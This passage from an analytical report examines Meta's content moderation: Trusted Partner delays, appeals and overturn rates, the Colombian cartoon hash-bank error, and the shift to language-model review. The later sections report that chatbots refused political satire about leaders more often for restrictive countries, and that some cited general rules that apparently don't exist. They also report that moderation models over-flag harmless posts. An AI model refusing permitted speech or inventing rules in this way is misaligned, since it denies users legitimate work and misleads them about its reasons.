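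Internews, itself a partner, interviewed or surveyed 24 partners about their experience. Replies had taken from one day to eight months, and some reports never got a reply. Internews once waited 232 days for an answer about posts it considered incitement against LGBT people before learning that Meta would leave them up. More than a third of the partners interviewed had waited several months for a reply, and two had stopped reporting because of the silence and delays.

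After Russia's invasion in 2022, partners in Ukraine typically heard back from Meta within 24 to 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia regularly waited weeks or months for answers to similar reports about the war in Tigray. Meta could apparently respond quickly when it made the process a priority.

Internews recruited people for its review through its own contacts, and unhappy partners may have been more eager to talk. Meta objected that such a small sample didn't give a full or accurate picture, and it blamed earlier delays largely on the pandemic. Most partners reported some improvement since 2021. But Meta had declined to tell its other partners about the review, and it wouldn't disclose its average response time, which would have been the easiest way to answer the criticism.

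Outside Ukraine, the partners with the best results wrote directly to someone they knew at Meta, often on WhatsApp or Signal. One partner got much faster answers after Meta appointed a new public policy contact for the partner's country, who understood the issues and offered to follow up on reports. Another worried that its reports would go unanswered if Meta laid off the one employee who helped. As with cross-check, but on a smaller scale, careful attention goes to people with connections.

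In its human rights report for 2025, Meta (2026) says the programme led it to remove more than 60,000 items that year, or about 165 a day. Partners still seem to use the channel a good deal, but the figure doesn't show how long they waited or how many reports Meta turned down, so it doesn't address the main complaint.

### Who can ask and who decides

Who can trigger an escalation determines which mistakes specialists see. Software can pick out posts with large audiences or a high chance of error, but it can't distinguish a post that breaks only the letter of a rule from any other violation. A frontline reviewer might notice the difference and ask about it, if her manager lets her. Local organisations can explain a threat that neither software nor reviewers would recognise. Press coverage can trigger an escalation when all of these fail, as the article about the murdered man did, but often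 only after the harm has happened.

Meta also has to decide whose advice specialists should hear. The Board wanted posts that matter for human rights or the public interest to go to a team that would set aside business considerations and not report to government-relations staff. Meta replied that business considerations would always be part of its operations, and that public policy staff were only one of many groups it consulted. It promised to refine its safeguards against bias.

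Public policy staff deal with governments whose officials or allies may be behind the posts in question, and some Trusted Partners feared that these staff could see who had reported what. But one partner got faster answers through a contact who held this kind of job. A sensible compromise would be for such staff to explain a slogan or a local feud in writing, without learning who reported the post, and for someone who doesn't deal with the government to make the decision.

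### Making one answer serve many posts

Even a well-staffed platform can't send every doubtful post to a specialist. If a hard case takes 20 minutes, including translation and background, a specialist can decide 21 in a seven-hour day. Handling the 10,000 or so posts that reached this level through cross-check each day would take about 480 specialists. Reviewing 1% of Meta's 100 million daily enforcement attempts the same way would take nearly 48,000. Specialists can help more people only if the levels below can use their answers.

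Meta consults local experts about some dangerous rumours. As fighting intensified in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in 2025, it asked Trusted Partners which false claims might lead to violence. Meta can designate such a claim as "pre-reviewed" and look for it in other posts, so the experts presumably don't have to explain the rumour each time someone repeats it.

A decision about a rumour is fairly easy to reuse because the claim stays much the same from post to post. A decision about our greeting with the slur is harder to reuse. A specialist might leave the post up because members of the group are allowed to greet each other with this word, and frontline reviewers could apply that rule to other posts. Or she might leave it up because these particular people are obviously old friends, a reason nobody can apply to a different thread. If she records only that the post stays up, a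 classifier trained on her decision could learn the wrong rule.

Meta has also turned answers into exemptions for particular accounts. Its spam classifier kept flagging some reputable publishers because they post so often, so a "technical correction" automatically blocks the spam penalty for them. In 2022 such exemptions blocked about 1,000 enforcement actions a day. Each exemption may have been sensible, but in the past different teams had given the same account different exemptions, which together protected some accounts from a wide range of penalties. Meta told the Oversight Board that this was inadvertent. The Board later reported that the exemption list had shrunk by more than half.

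Past decisions could also show where extra review wastes time. The Board suggested that if reviewers rarely overturned flags for a certain violation or language, Meta could act on those posts sooner. Meta refused to base decisions on this history because doing so could create an assumption of guilt before anyone had looked at the post. This worry is reasonable, especially for a language in which the first reviews are poor. But the general track already ranked posts partly by the estimated chance that they had been flagged by mistake, and such estimates normally come from past decisions.

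A specialist could make her answer more useful by recording the reason for it, which other posts it covers, and when someone should reconsider it. Most entries on Meta's cross-check list already expired after a year unless the company renewed them, and exceptions to the rules could expire the same way.

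## Correcting decisions through appeals and outside review

Few posts reach a specialist, so if Meta wrongly removes our greeting, its author will probably have to start the correction herself. She can appeal to Meta and, if she lives in the EU, ask an independent dispute body to review the case. She may also be able to go to the Oversight Board or to court.

### Four ways to challenge a decision

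Only internal appeals handle large numbers of cases. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer them free of charge in the EU to people whose posts or accounts they restricted and to people whose reports they rejected. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard counted 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome across the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025.

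The Oversight Board chooses its cases from appeals by users who have already gone through Meta's own process and from cases Meta refers. One recent case took four and a half months from selection to decision, according to the Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026). Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post but can reject the accompanying recommendations.

A user who loses a post for using a slur about themselves or in a friendly way can have a good case on appeal. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists five such appeals under the title "Slurs in Positive Context". Meta reversed its decisions after the Board selected the cases. But these were the Board's 36th to 40th cases of 2026, while Meta, by its own count, makes more than half a million wrong removals a day.

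The EU's dispute bodies are newer. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, is free for users and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about 12,400 of which it could accept. Appeals Centre Europe points out that before such bodies existed, a user who lost her appeal had to decide whether she had the time and money to go to court.

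| Route | Who can use it | Time | Volume | Does it bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | Affected users, and people whose reports the platform turned down | No fixed number of days in EU law | 45.3 million decided in the EU in half a year | It is the platform's own decision |
| Oversight Board | Users of Meta's platforms, and Meta | Months | Dozens of posts a year | Yes for the post, no for recommendations |
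| EU dispute body | People and organisations in the EU | 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe | 14,989 disputes submitted in half a year | No, but the platform must engage in good faith |
| Court | Anyone with a legal claim | Often the slowest | Not in the platforms' figures | Yes |

Most of these routes only check whether the platform followed its own rules. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU under their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Appeals Centre Europe considers human rights when it interprets those terms but doesn't comment on the policy in general. A user who thinks a rule allows too much or too little can really only hope that the Oversight Board picks her case and recommends changing the rule.

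### How often the first decision falls

In Maynard's tally, platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they ruled on. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 9.6% at YouTube and 11.8% at Snapchat. Online shops had much higher rates, with 67.1% at Amazon and 93.5% at SHEIN. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes. The European Commission counted 165 million internal appeals over the law's first two years, with a reversal rate of 30%.

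Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which it could see the content.

| What the user challenged | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| A removed post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

In another 7,378 cases the platform didn't send the content, so the centre decided for the user by default, without anyone judging the case. With those cases included, the platforms lost 88% of the time. Defaults probably explain much of the 85.5% loss rate that Maynard found for platforms across all out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025. He wondered whether stronger cases survive to that stage or whether platforms are too generous to themselves in the first review, and either may also be true.

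A platform may not act on a dispute even when the user wins on the merits. The centre reviewed more than 1,000 disputes that three campaign groups brought about posts left up, and it sided with the groups 68% of the time. It knew of only a handful of those decisions that platforms had carried out. By contrast, a Czech photographer got an artistic nude back on Facebook about three months after submitting a dispute.

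### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to "a self-graded error rate". TikTok's figures show why relying on this rate is risky. The company says later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions, according to Global Dating Insights, yet it reversed its original decision in 46.2% of the complaints it ruled on in the same half-year.

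A platform can make few mistakes overall and still reverse a large share of the decisions that users appeal. Suppose TikTok removes 1,000 posts and gets 24 of them wrong. If users appeal 20 of those 24 removals and only 23 of the other 976, TikTok will reverse 20 of the 43 appealed decisions, or 46.5%. People who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, so mistakes should be much more common among appealed removals than among removals as a whole.

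The same overturn rate can also occur when the error rate is very high. The table shows two imaginary platforms whose appeal reviewers always give the right answer.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed by mistake | 20,000 (2%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Appeals against mistaken removals | 4,000 (20% of them) | 4,000 (2% of them) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 6,000 | 6,000 |
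| Overturn rate | 40% | 40% |
| Mistakes that nobody appeals | 16,000 | 196,000 |

An outsider who saw only the appeals couldn't tell these platforms apart, although B makes ten times as many mistakes. B's users might appeal less because the button is hard to find, or because they have learned not to bother. More generally, if e is the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrong removals that people appeal and b the share of correct ones that they appeal,

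overturn rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

Platforms publish estimates of the left side, but e can't be worked out without knowing a and b.

Those two shares vary a lot. YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users from its complaint system for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, so its low reversal rate may reflect who complains more than how well it moderates. YouTube may also be too quick to call a complaint unfounded. At SHEIN, a seller might get a listing back by supplying a missing document, even if the original removal was reasonable.

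The outcome of an appeal doesn't prove whether the original decision was right. A hurried reviewer may uphold a mistake, and a platform may give in because restoring one post is easier than arguing. When Meta reverses itself after the Oversight Board picks a case, it may have only just noticed the mistake, or it may want to avoid defending the decision in public.

These figures largely omit posts that platforms wrongly left up. Whoever wrote an abusive post won't complain that it stayed up, and the target may never see it. An appeal requires someone to find the post, report it, and then challenge the platform's decision. Tumblr received only 161 appeals against its decisions on reports in the EU in the first half of 2025. It classed 159 as invalid and approved none, according to *Report Appeals* by Tumblr's owner, Automattic.

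At Appeals Centre Europe, by contrast, 39% of eligible disputes concerned posts left up, and the three campaign groups submitted nearly half of the disputes of this kind that the centre reviewed. It sided with one group 84% of the time and with another 64%. The groups worked in different languages and looked for different things, so these rates depend on how they searched as well as on the platforms' mistakes.

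Overturn rates are still useful for deciding where to look for errors. The centre overturned 65 of 100 removals under rules on restricted goods, such as drugs or weapons, but none of the 19 decisions to leave such posts up. For hate speech, it overturned 35 of 77 removals and 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave posts up. This is some evidence that platforms are too strict about restricted goods and too lenient about hate speech. Platforms would need to recheck a random sample of posts, including ones they left alone, to find out how often they are wrong.

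### One cartoon and 215 appeals

An appeal normally corrects one decision about one post. This is a poor remedy when software has applied the same decision to many other posts, as the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia commented with a cartoon that turned the national police crest into a picture of three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed the comment 16 months later, when it had three views and no user had reported it.

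The removal came from what Meta calls a Media Matching Service bank, a collection of images that people have already judged. Software converts each image into a string of data called a hash, compares it with the hashes of other posts, and applies the stored decision to any match. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search old posts. This is presumably how the software found a comment from 2020.

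Meta told the Board that a human reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon into a bank for criminal organisations. It also said that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank. So two reviewers may have made the same mistake, or the safeguard may have failed in some other way.

Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 won. The user in this case was apparently one of the five who lost. A second reviewer upheld the removal under a different rule, about violence and incitement, and Meta later admitted that this decision was wrong too.

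The 210 users who won their appeals got their posts back, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. Meta's systems had detected the pattern and alerted an engineering team around the time of the removal, but nobody had acted on the alert when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta then restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties. It barred the Board from publishing how many posts the bank had removed.

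A platform that automatically applies one human decision to other cases needs a way to reverse it in all of them without waiting for every affected user to appeal. The platform has to track where the decision was applied and notice when appeals keep contradicting it. Someone also needs the authority to withdraw the decision by a deadline and undo its effects, including strikes against accounts. In 2022, Meta had a warning system but apparently no deadline for responding to its warnings.

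Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in 2023, describes several fixes. The most useful is an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, until someone reviews the posts again. If the limit had been five, the cartoon would probably have reached it after five or six decided appeals. Some image banks also flagged images that drew many appeals within 48 hours. But different teams run the banks, and Meta planned to extend these measures gradually. Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks, saying the rates could mislead without context.

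A circuit breaker works only if people appeal and the appeal reviewers judge the content independently. Banks can also give guidance to reviewers, which may lead them to repeat the stored mistake. Checking a random sample of banked images would catch some errors that produce no appeals. A mistake is even harder to recall if it has been shared outside the company. CDT (2022), an American digital rights group, pointed out that Meta takes part in a hash database that several companies use against terrorism, although it was unclear whether the Colombian bank was linked to it.

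The cartoon was also an easy case because it broke no rule wherever people posted it. One person may post a photograph of a beating to praise the violence and another to condemn it, but the photograph has the same hash in both posts. A correct decision about the first post would be wrong if software applied it to the second. When software finds a match for such an image, it should send the post to a reviewer with the earlier decision and the reason for it.

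### The banned account

In 2025 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Oversight Board agreed with the ban in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision about a disabled account, but was much less satisfied with Meta's decision process.

Meta found the threats only because the journalist knew people who worked there. After her first complaint, it removed a post that used a sexual insult against her but missed the two posts with the bullseye, which it found after a second complaint. The Board observed that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. It had made a similar point about cross-check.

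The account holder had received ten earlier restrictions, seven of them for 30 days, but they only stopped him from broadcasting live. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, so it had few options between these restrictions and a permanent ban. The Board also wanted clearer criteria for bans, as long as they left reviewers some discretion.

More than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's terms. Most said their own accounts had been banned wrongly or without an explanation they understood, and many believed that software had decided even their appeals. The Board couldn't take their cases because its charter doesn't let users appeal account bans. It heard this one because Meta referred it. Meta presented it as a hard case about political speech, but it involved death threats, which are among the clearest reasons for a ban. The commenters' complaints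 would have been a much harder test. The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot.

EU users have had little more success elsewhere. By March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which more than 5,000 were within its scope. It got the content it needed to decide on the merits in fewer than 150 cases.

### What the Oversight Board can change

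The Board hears too few cases to serve as a court of appeal for most ordinary users. The stronger argument for it is that reviewing one case can expose a fault affecting thousands of people. The cartoon had three views, but the Board asked Meta 26 questions about it, and Meta fully answered 24. Outsiders learned about the unanswered alert from those answers. Nobody had learned from the 210 successful appeals why the removals kept happening.

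It is harder to establish whether Meta then fixes the fault, because both Meta's and the Oversight Board's figures include steps that fall well short of implementation. Meta says it has committed to implement, or to explore the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) claims that Meta has implemented or made progress on 74% of more than 300 recommendations, and says Meta has to supply proof.

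Of the 89 recommendations in an appendix to Meta's report for the second half of 2025, Meta listed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term work, and had stopped reporting on the other two. "Complete" can mean that Meta did part of what the Board asked and doesn't plan to do more. For example, the Board asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, its old tool for following public posts, access to the replacement within three weeks, and to show that it had done so for at least 75% of them. Meta built a new application portal, declined to share the list of former users, and marked the recommendation complete.

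In 2024, Meta adopted the Oversight Board's recommendation to label AI-generated or altered content. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) also credits the Board's guidance with more specific notices to people whose posts Meta removes after formal government reports. Over a year, the share of users who received notices rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

Meta also pays for the Board. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added an undisclosed amount to keep the Board running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). If the Board ruled on 100 posts a year, each ruling would cost at least $300,000. That is far too much to spend on settling individual complaints, but it could be worthwhile if each case led to a repair like the circuit breaker.

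Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, which should make it harder for the company to punish a particular ruling. Meta still decides whether to renew the funding, but the Board has openly criticised it over cross-check and the January 2025 rules. The Board's dependence on Meta for cases and information may matter more. Meta can withhold a figure, as it did with the cartoon, and it decided which banned account the Board would see first. Letting the Board choose from users' appeals against bans would remove some of that control, and the Board wouldn't have to hear many to learn whether the 750 commenters were right.

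## Replacing human reviewers with language models

Many people who wrote to the Oversight Board about their bans believed no human had read their appeals. Meta has since begun replacing much of the human review on Facebook and Instagram with large language models.

### Without reviewers in 2020

Facebook had to do without many of its human reviewers during the COVID-19 pandemic, because contractors working from home couldn't view the most harmful material for health and safety reasons. In Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023), Julie Inman Grant, Australia's online safety regulator, recalls that Facebook told her agency it was using AI in place of these reviewers. The company admitted that the AI was still very imperfect and that humans had to stay involved. Her agency saw a 600% increase in illegal and harmful content on Facebook and Instagram during the pandemic.

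Missing reviewers can't explain all of that, since people also spent more time online and may have complained more. Facebook also found more hate speech over the same period, which it credited to better software. So the software may have removed more of what it recognised while more of everything else stayed up. Anyone who looked only at the number of removals could have thought the system was coping well.

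With fewer reviewers, a classifier also gets fewer new labels, so it falls behind when people invent new insults or use old ones in new ways. Language models might avoid this problem.

### Giving the rules to a model

A language model can work directly from a written rule, whereas a classifier learns the rule only through past decisions. For each post, software builds a prompt from the policy, the post's text and images, and a list of permitted answers, such as "threat", "intolerance" or "safe". The model picks an answer, and the software labels, hides or removes the post accordingly. The platform changes the rule by editing its text, although the small models in eBay's tests sometimes kept giving the same decisions as before after the policy changed.

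*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policies, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute would need almost two hours to read Meta's once, so she has to work from memory. A model can process the whole text for every post.

Language models are also cheaper than human reviewers. Running Google's Gemini 3.5 over 4,000 posts cost Majumdar and colleagues between $26 and $49, or about one cent per post. In the staffing simulation for Twitter, a reviewer paid $20 an hour who judged 100 tweets an hour cost 20 cents per tweet.

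The main drawback of using language models for deferral is that they normally answer without a usable measure of doubt. A model will label an ambiguous post, such as a greeting that contains a slur, as readily as a beheading video. A platform has to find the doubtful posts some other way, for example by running two different models and sending the posts they disagree on to a person.

When the question is clear, a model with written instructions can be very accurate. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers had to identify the refusals among 13,524 chatbot answers. Telling whether a chatbot wrote a requested poem, for example, rarely requires a value judgment. The researchers wrote criteria for each type of request, had a model apply them to a sample, and revised the instructions until its labels almost always matched their own. On 390 new answers,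 the model agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. The reviewers also agreed closely with each other, scoring 0.964 on a measure similar to kappa.

### From early tests to half of all reviews

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models and names Accenture as one of the vendors. Meta has thousands of contract reviewers and didn't say how many it would cut, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

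Meta published early results. The systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which a review team had caught. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. The systems found twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as the review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. A broader test reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

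These results are useful, but most concern fraud or impersonation, where the uncertainty is usually about facts. Once you know who runs an account, you know whether it is impersonating a celebrity. None of the results concerns slurs, threats or political speech, where people can disagree even when they have all the facts.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says people will continue to write the policies, train and test the models, and make the "most complex, high‑impact decisions", such as the final decision on appeals from users whose accounts were disabled. Users can still appeal when Meta removes a post, but Meta doesn't promise that a person will read those appeals. Meta says it will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only when a model has consistently outperformed the existing systems in all its tests.

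By June the change seemed much further along than "the next few years" had suggested. The Financial Times' *Meta looks to AI to review harmful content in cost-cutting drive* (2026) prompted reports that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, and that Meta wanted to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says that Meta reached the halfway point in 2025, but iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) and Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, which summarise the same article, both give 2026. The later date fits better with Meta's March announcement, which described early tests and a future rollout.

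*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) reports that the newspaper's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year and saw it mainly as a way to help pay for Meta's enormous investments in AI. Meta denied this and said it aimed to improve enforcement. A company could want a cheaper and slightly better system for either reason. The motive matters mostly because it affects how much of the savings Meta spends on people for the hard cases.

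Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the company was moving too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that there weren't enough measures of how well the models worked. Meta rejected the criticism. In November, employees told the Guardian much the same. They described "skeleton teams", some with two-thirds or half of their former staff, and models that often miss nuance, particularly outside English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One employee had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem before learning that Meta had disbanded them.

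Another employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta now found it very hard to get help with a highly nuanced case. This is worse than when Trusted Partners got their best results through personal contacts, which was unfair but at least got them an answer.

The critics are anonymous, and people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may think badly of the replacement. Outside evidence is limited. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise is steep, but the numbers are tiny for a company of Meta's size, and the rise may only mean that more people have heard of the group.

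### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta replied to the employees that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. If human reviewers got 10% of posts wrong, the models would get 8.7% wrong, a modest improvement.

An average can also improve while performance declines where judgment matters most. If 80% of reviewers' mistakes concerned spam and scams and 20% concerned hate speech and bullying, models that made 25% fewer mistakes of the first kind and 35% more of the second would still reduce the total by 13%. Meta's early results make this pattern plausible, because its best examples come from fraud, but the single figure isn't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

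Counting mistakes requires deciding what the right answers are. Meta says it compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", so a mistake presumably means a disagreement with them. According to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If the most experienced reviewers also decided those appeals, Meta may have trained and tested the models on the same people's judgments.

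As with reviewers who learn to match their auditors, a model that copied the experts' mistakes would score better on Meta's test than frontline reviewers who applied the rule correctly. Appeals are also an unusual set of cases to learn from because most come from people who know how to complain.

It also matters which humans the models beat. If they were contractors with 20 seconds for each post, the test shows only that a model does better than a hurried reviewer. The same reviewer might do better than the model if she had two minutes and could read the whole thread. The fairest test would include reviewers under both conditions, and would have people outside Meta judge the posts without seeing the reviewers' or the model's answers. When those people disagreed about values, Meta would report the disagreement instead of counting one side as mistaken.

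Soon after the March announcement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) urged Meta in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also wanted regular audits of the models' actual decisions. They were hopeful that the technology could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages.

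### Two models, one policy

Majumdar and colleagues tested models on posts from Bluesky, a smaller social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. They collected four sets of 1,000 posts: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

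On the random posts, Gemini 3.5 scored nearly three times as high as Bluesky's own moderation on a measure that combines how many violations a system finds with how many of its flags are right. But harmful posts are rare, so this result depends on only about two dozen of them. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, which fit a total of 24 violations.

| System | Violations found, out of 24 | Harmless posts flagged |
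|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 15 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 14 | 31 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 3 | 0 |

The models clearly found more than Bluesky did, but one or two posts either way would change the models' ranking. They also made mistakes that Bluesky didn't. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts over ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. If Gemini's rate of flagging harmless posts held across all of them, it would flag nearly 50,000 harmless posts a day.

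The models did much better on the posts that resembled ones Bluesky had labelled. They found 84–88% of the violations, and 72–80% of their flags were right. Bluesky's own moderation scored zero on these posts only because Majumdar and colleagues had picked ones that it had left unlabelled.

When given only short definitions of each label, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts they flagged. For the best models, examples of earlier decisions worked about as well as the detailed rules they replaced, provided the examples were typical of each label. Results were much worse when the examples were the past cases most similar to the post being reviewed.

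Apart from ten safe posts, all the examples were posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful. A model judging a borderline joke would therefore be shown the most similar jokes that had broken the rules, but none of the similar jokes that Bluesky had left alone. Any platform that keeps better records of its removals than of its decisions to leave posts up could have the same problem.

The study is most relevant to value judgments where it compares Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 under the same full policy. The two models usually gave the same label. When they didn't, they often differed over which kind of harm a post contained, or over whether it was rude or safe. For example, Gemma labeled a crude insult involving Christ intolerant, citing the attack on Christian belief, while Qwen labeled it merely rude, citing the language. When they disagreed over whether a post was rude or safe, Gemma tended to cite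 the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions.

A model's stated reason is weak evidence of what produced its answer. In its own study, the Oversight Board found that models cited general rules that apparently didn't exist. Still, the pattern of citations suggests that the two models differ in how much weight they give a rule and its exceptions, as two people might.

Two of the researchers then independently judged whether Gemma, Qwen, both or neither had made the better decision on each disputed post. Their kappa was only 0.27, and they agreed on just 40% of the rude-or-safe disputes.

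People agree about moderation more than this result suggests. The kappa for the original labels on all 4,000 posts was 0.81, and it was bound to fall on a set made up only of disputed posts. The judges were also researchers, not trained moderators, and some of their disagreement may have come from seeing posts without the surrounding conversation, which matters a lot for rudeness. But many of these posts may have no right answer that would show which model made the mistake.

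Choosing a model can amount to choosing a policy. The Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In March, Meta had assured users that its Community Standards weren't changing. But even under the same standards, a new model could apply the exceptions more narrowly and change the decisions on thousands of borderline posts on the day of the switch. Before switching, a platform could run both models on the same posts and have its policy team review the ones where they differ, so that the team at least knows which value judgments it is making.

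### Mistakes from the same supplier

Smaller sites often buy moderation from large technology companies. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five such services, including ones from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, by sending them about five million queries based on four datasets. The researchers could see only the services' answers, not how the services produced them.

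All five services missed too much implicit hate, which insults a group without a slur and sometimes without naming the group. For example, one sentence in the test data claims that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. The services were especially bad at catching implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hate speech, and often seemed to flag text just because it mentioned a group, for example with the word "black". OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

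Our greeting would therefore have a poor chance with any of them. The audited services are older than the models Meta uses now, and a newer model with a detailed policy may well do better. But Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard, which Meta trained to spot unsafe chatbot conversations, did worse than the general model it was based on, even with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. A model trained on one company's definition of harm may be hard to steer towards another company's.

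If hundreds of sites buy the same moderation service and one removes a joke, the others may remove it too. If each site had its own human reviewers, there would be a fair chance that at least one team would understand the joke.

The Oversight Board's study raises a similar worry about political speech. In March 2026, its researchers asked ten models from six companies for things like a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about a leader or government in one of ten places. Five of these places actively enforce laws against such criticism: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the places that actively enforce such laws, and 14% of those about the other five.

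The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia, so Thai law didn't apply to them. Gemini 3 Pro still declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand and mentioned the country's laws against insulting royalty. Some models claimed to have a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles. The study doesn't establish whether this comes from the training data, deliberate restrictions or something else.

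It also didn't test moderation, and a model that refuses to write a flyer might still correctly leave one up. The models refused to give opinions about the two groups of governments at similar rates, so the difference depends on the task. But platforms now moderate with the same kind of model, sometimes from the same companies, and people in those five restrictive places have the most to lose if a model treats criticism of their rulers as dangerous. A platform could test for this by swapping the names of leaders and countries in 1,000 critical posts and comparing how many of each version the model removes.

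### One answer for every post

A large staff makes scattered mistakes. If our greeting appeared in 10,000 posts and each reviewer had a 20% chance of wrongly removing it, the staff would remove about 2,000 of them. A single model that misapplies the exception for reclaimed slurs could remove all 10,000, and one that applies it correctly could leave them all up.

This consistency is partly a gain. The decision on a user's post no longer depends on which reviewer is on shift, and a platform can correct a misreading for everyone by editing a sentence in the model's instructions and rerunning the model on the posts it removed. The platform can also test a new rule on a million old posts before announcing it. Meta could have learned a lot from such a test before it changed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025.

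But the platform has to notice the misreading first, and consistency makes that harder. If reviewers leave up 8,000 of the greetings and remove 2,000, the platform can see from their disagreement that there is a problem, but if a model removes all 10,000, there is no disagreement to see. Only the users can then see the mistake, as with the Colombian cartoon that the platform kept removing because of a stored decision.

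The mistake then looks more and more like the rule in the records. If 300 of the 10,000 writers appeal, a person restores their posts, and Meta trains its next model on all recorded decisions, the training data will contain 9,700 examples that label the greeting a violation and 300 that don't. Human reviewers would have labeled 8,000 of the posts correctly. A platform can prevent this by recording whether a person or a model made each decision, and by testing its models only on labels from people who hadn't seen the model's answer.

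For languages with few reviewers, the gains could be large. Meta says its new systems work in languages that 98% of people online speak, compared with about 80 languages before. Maltese has only one listed reviewer, and a language model could moderate Maltese posts when she is unavailable. She could label 500 random Maltese posts in a few days, enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. But she couldn't settle how Maltese speakers feel about a disputed slur, because she is only one of them. If Meta lets her go because the model now works in Maltese, it won't have a reviewer to measure the model's error rate.

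Models can also spare people from watching videos that are horrible but easy to judge. This may be the best argument for using them, as long as the remaining reviewers don't end up watching mostly horrible videos.

### Fewer people to ask

Besides deciding on posts, frontline reviewers occasionally notice that a rule gives a stupid result and say so, even where managers discourage it. Suppose they review a million posts a day and raise questions about 0.5% of them, or 5,000. If models take over 90% of the posts and never escalate any, reviewers will raise only about 500 questions a day. The policy team could easily mistake the drop for a sign that the rules had become clearer.

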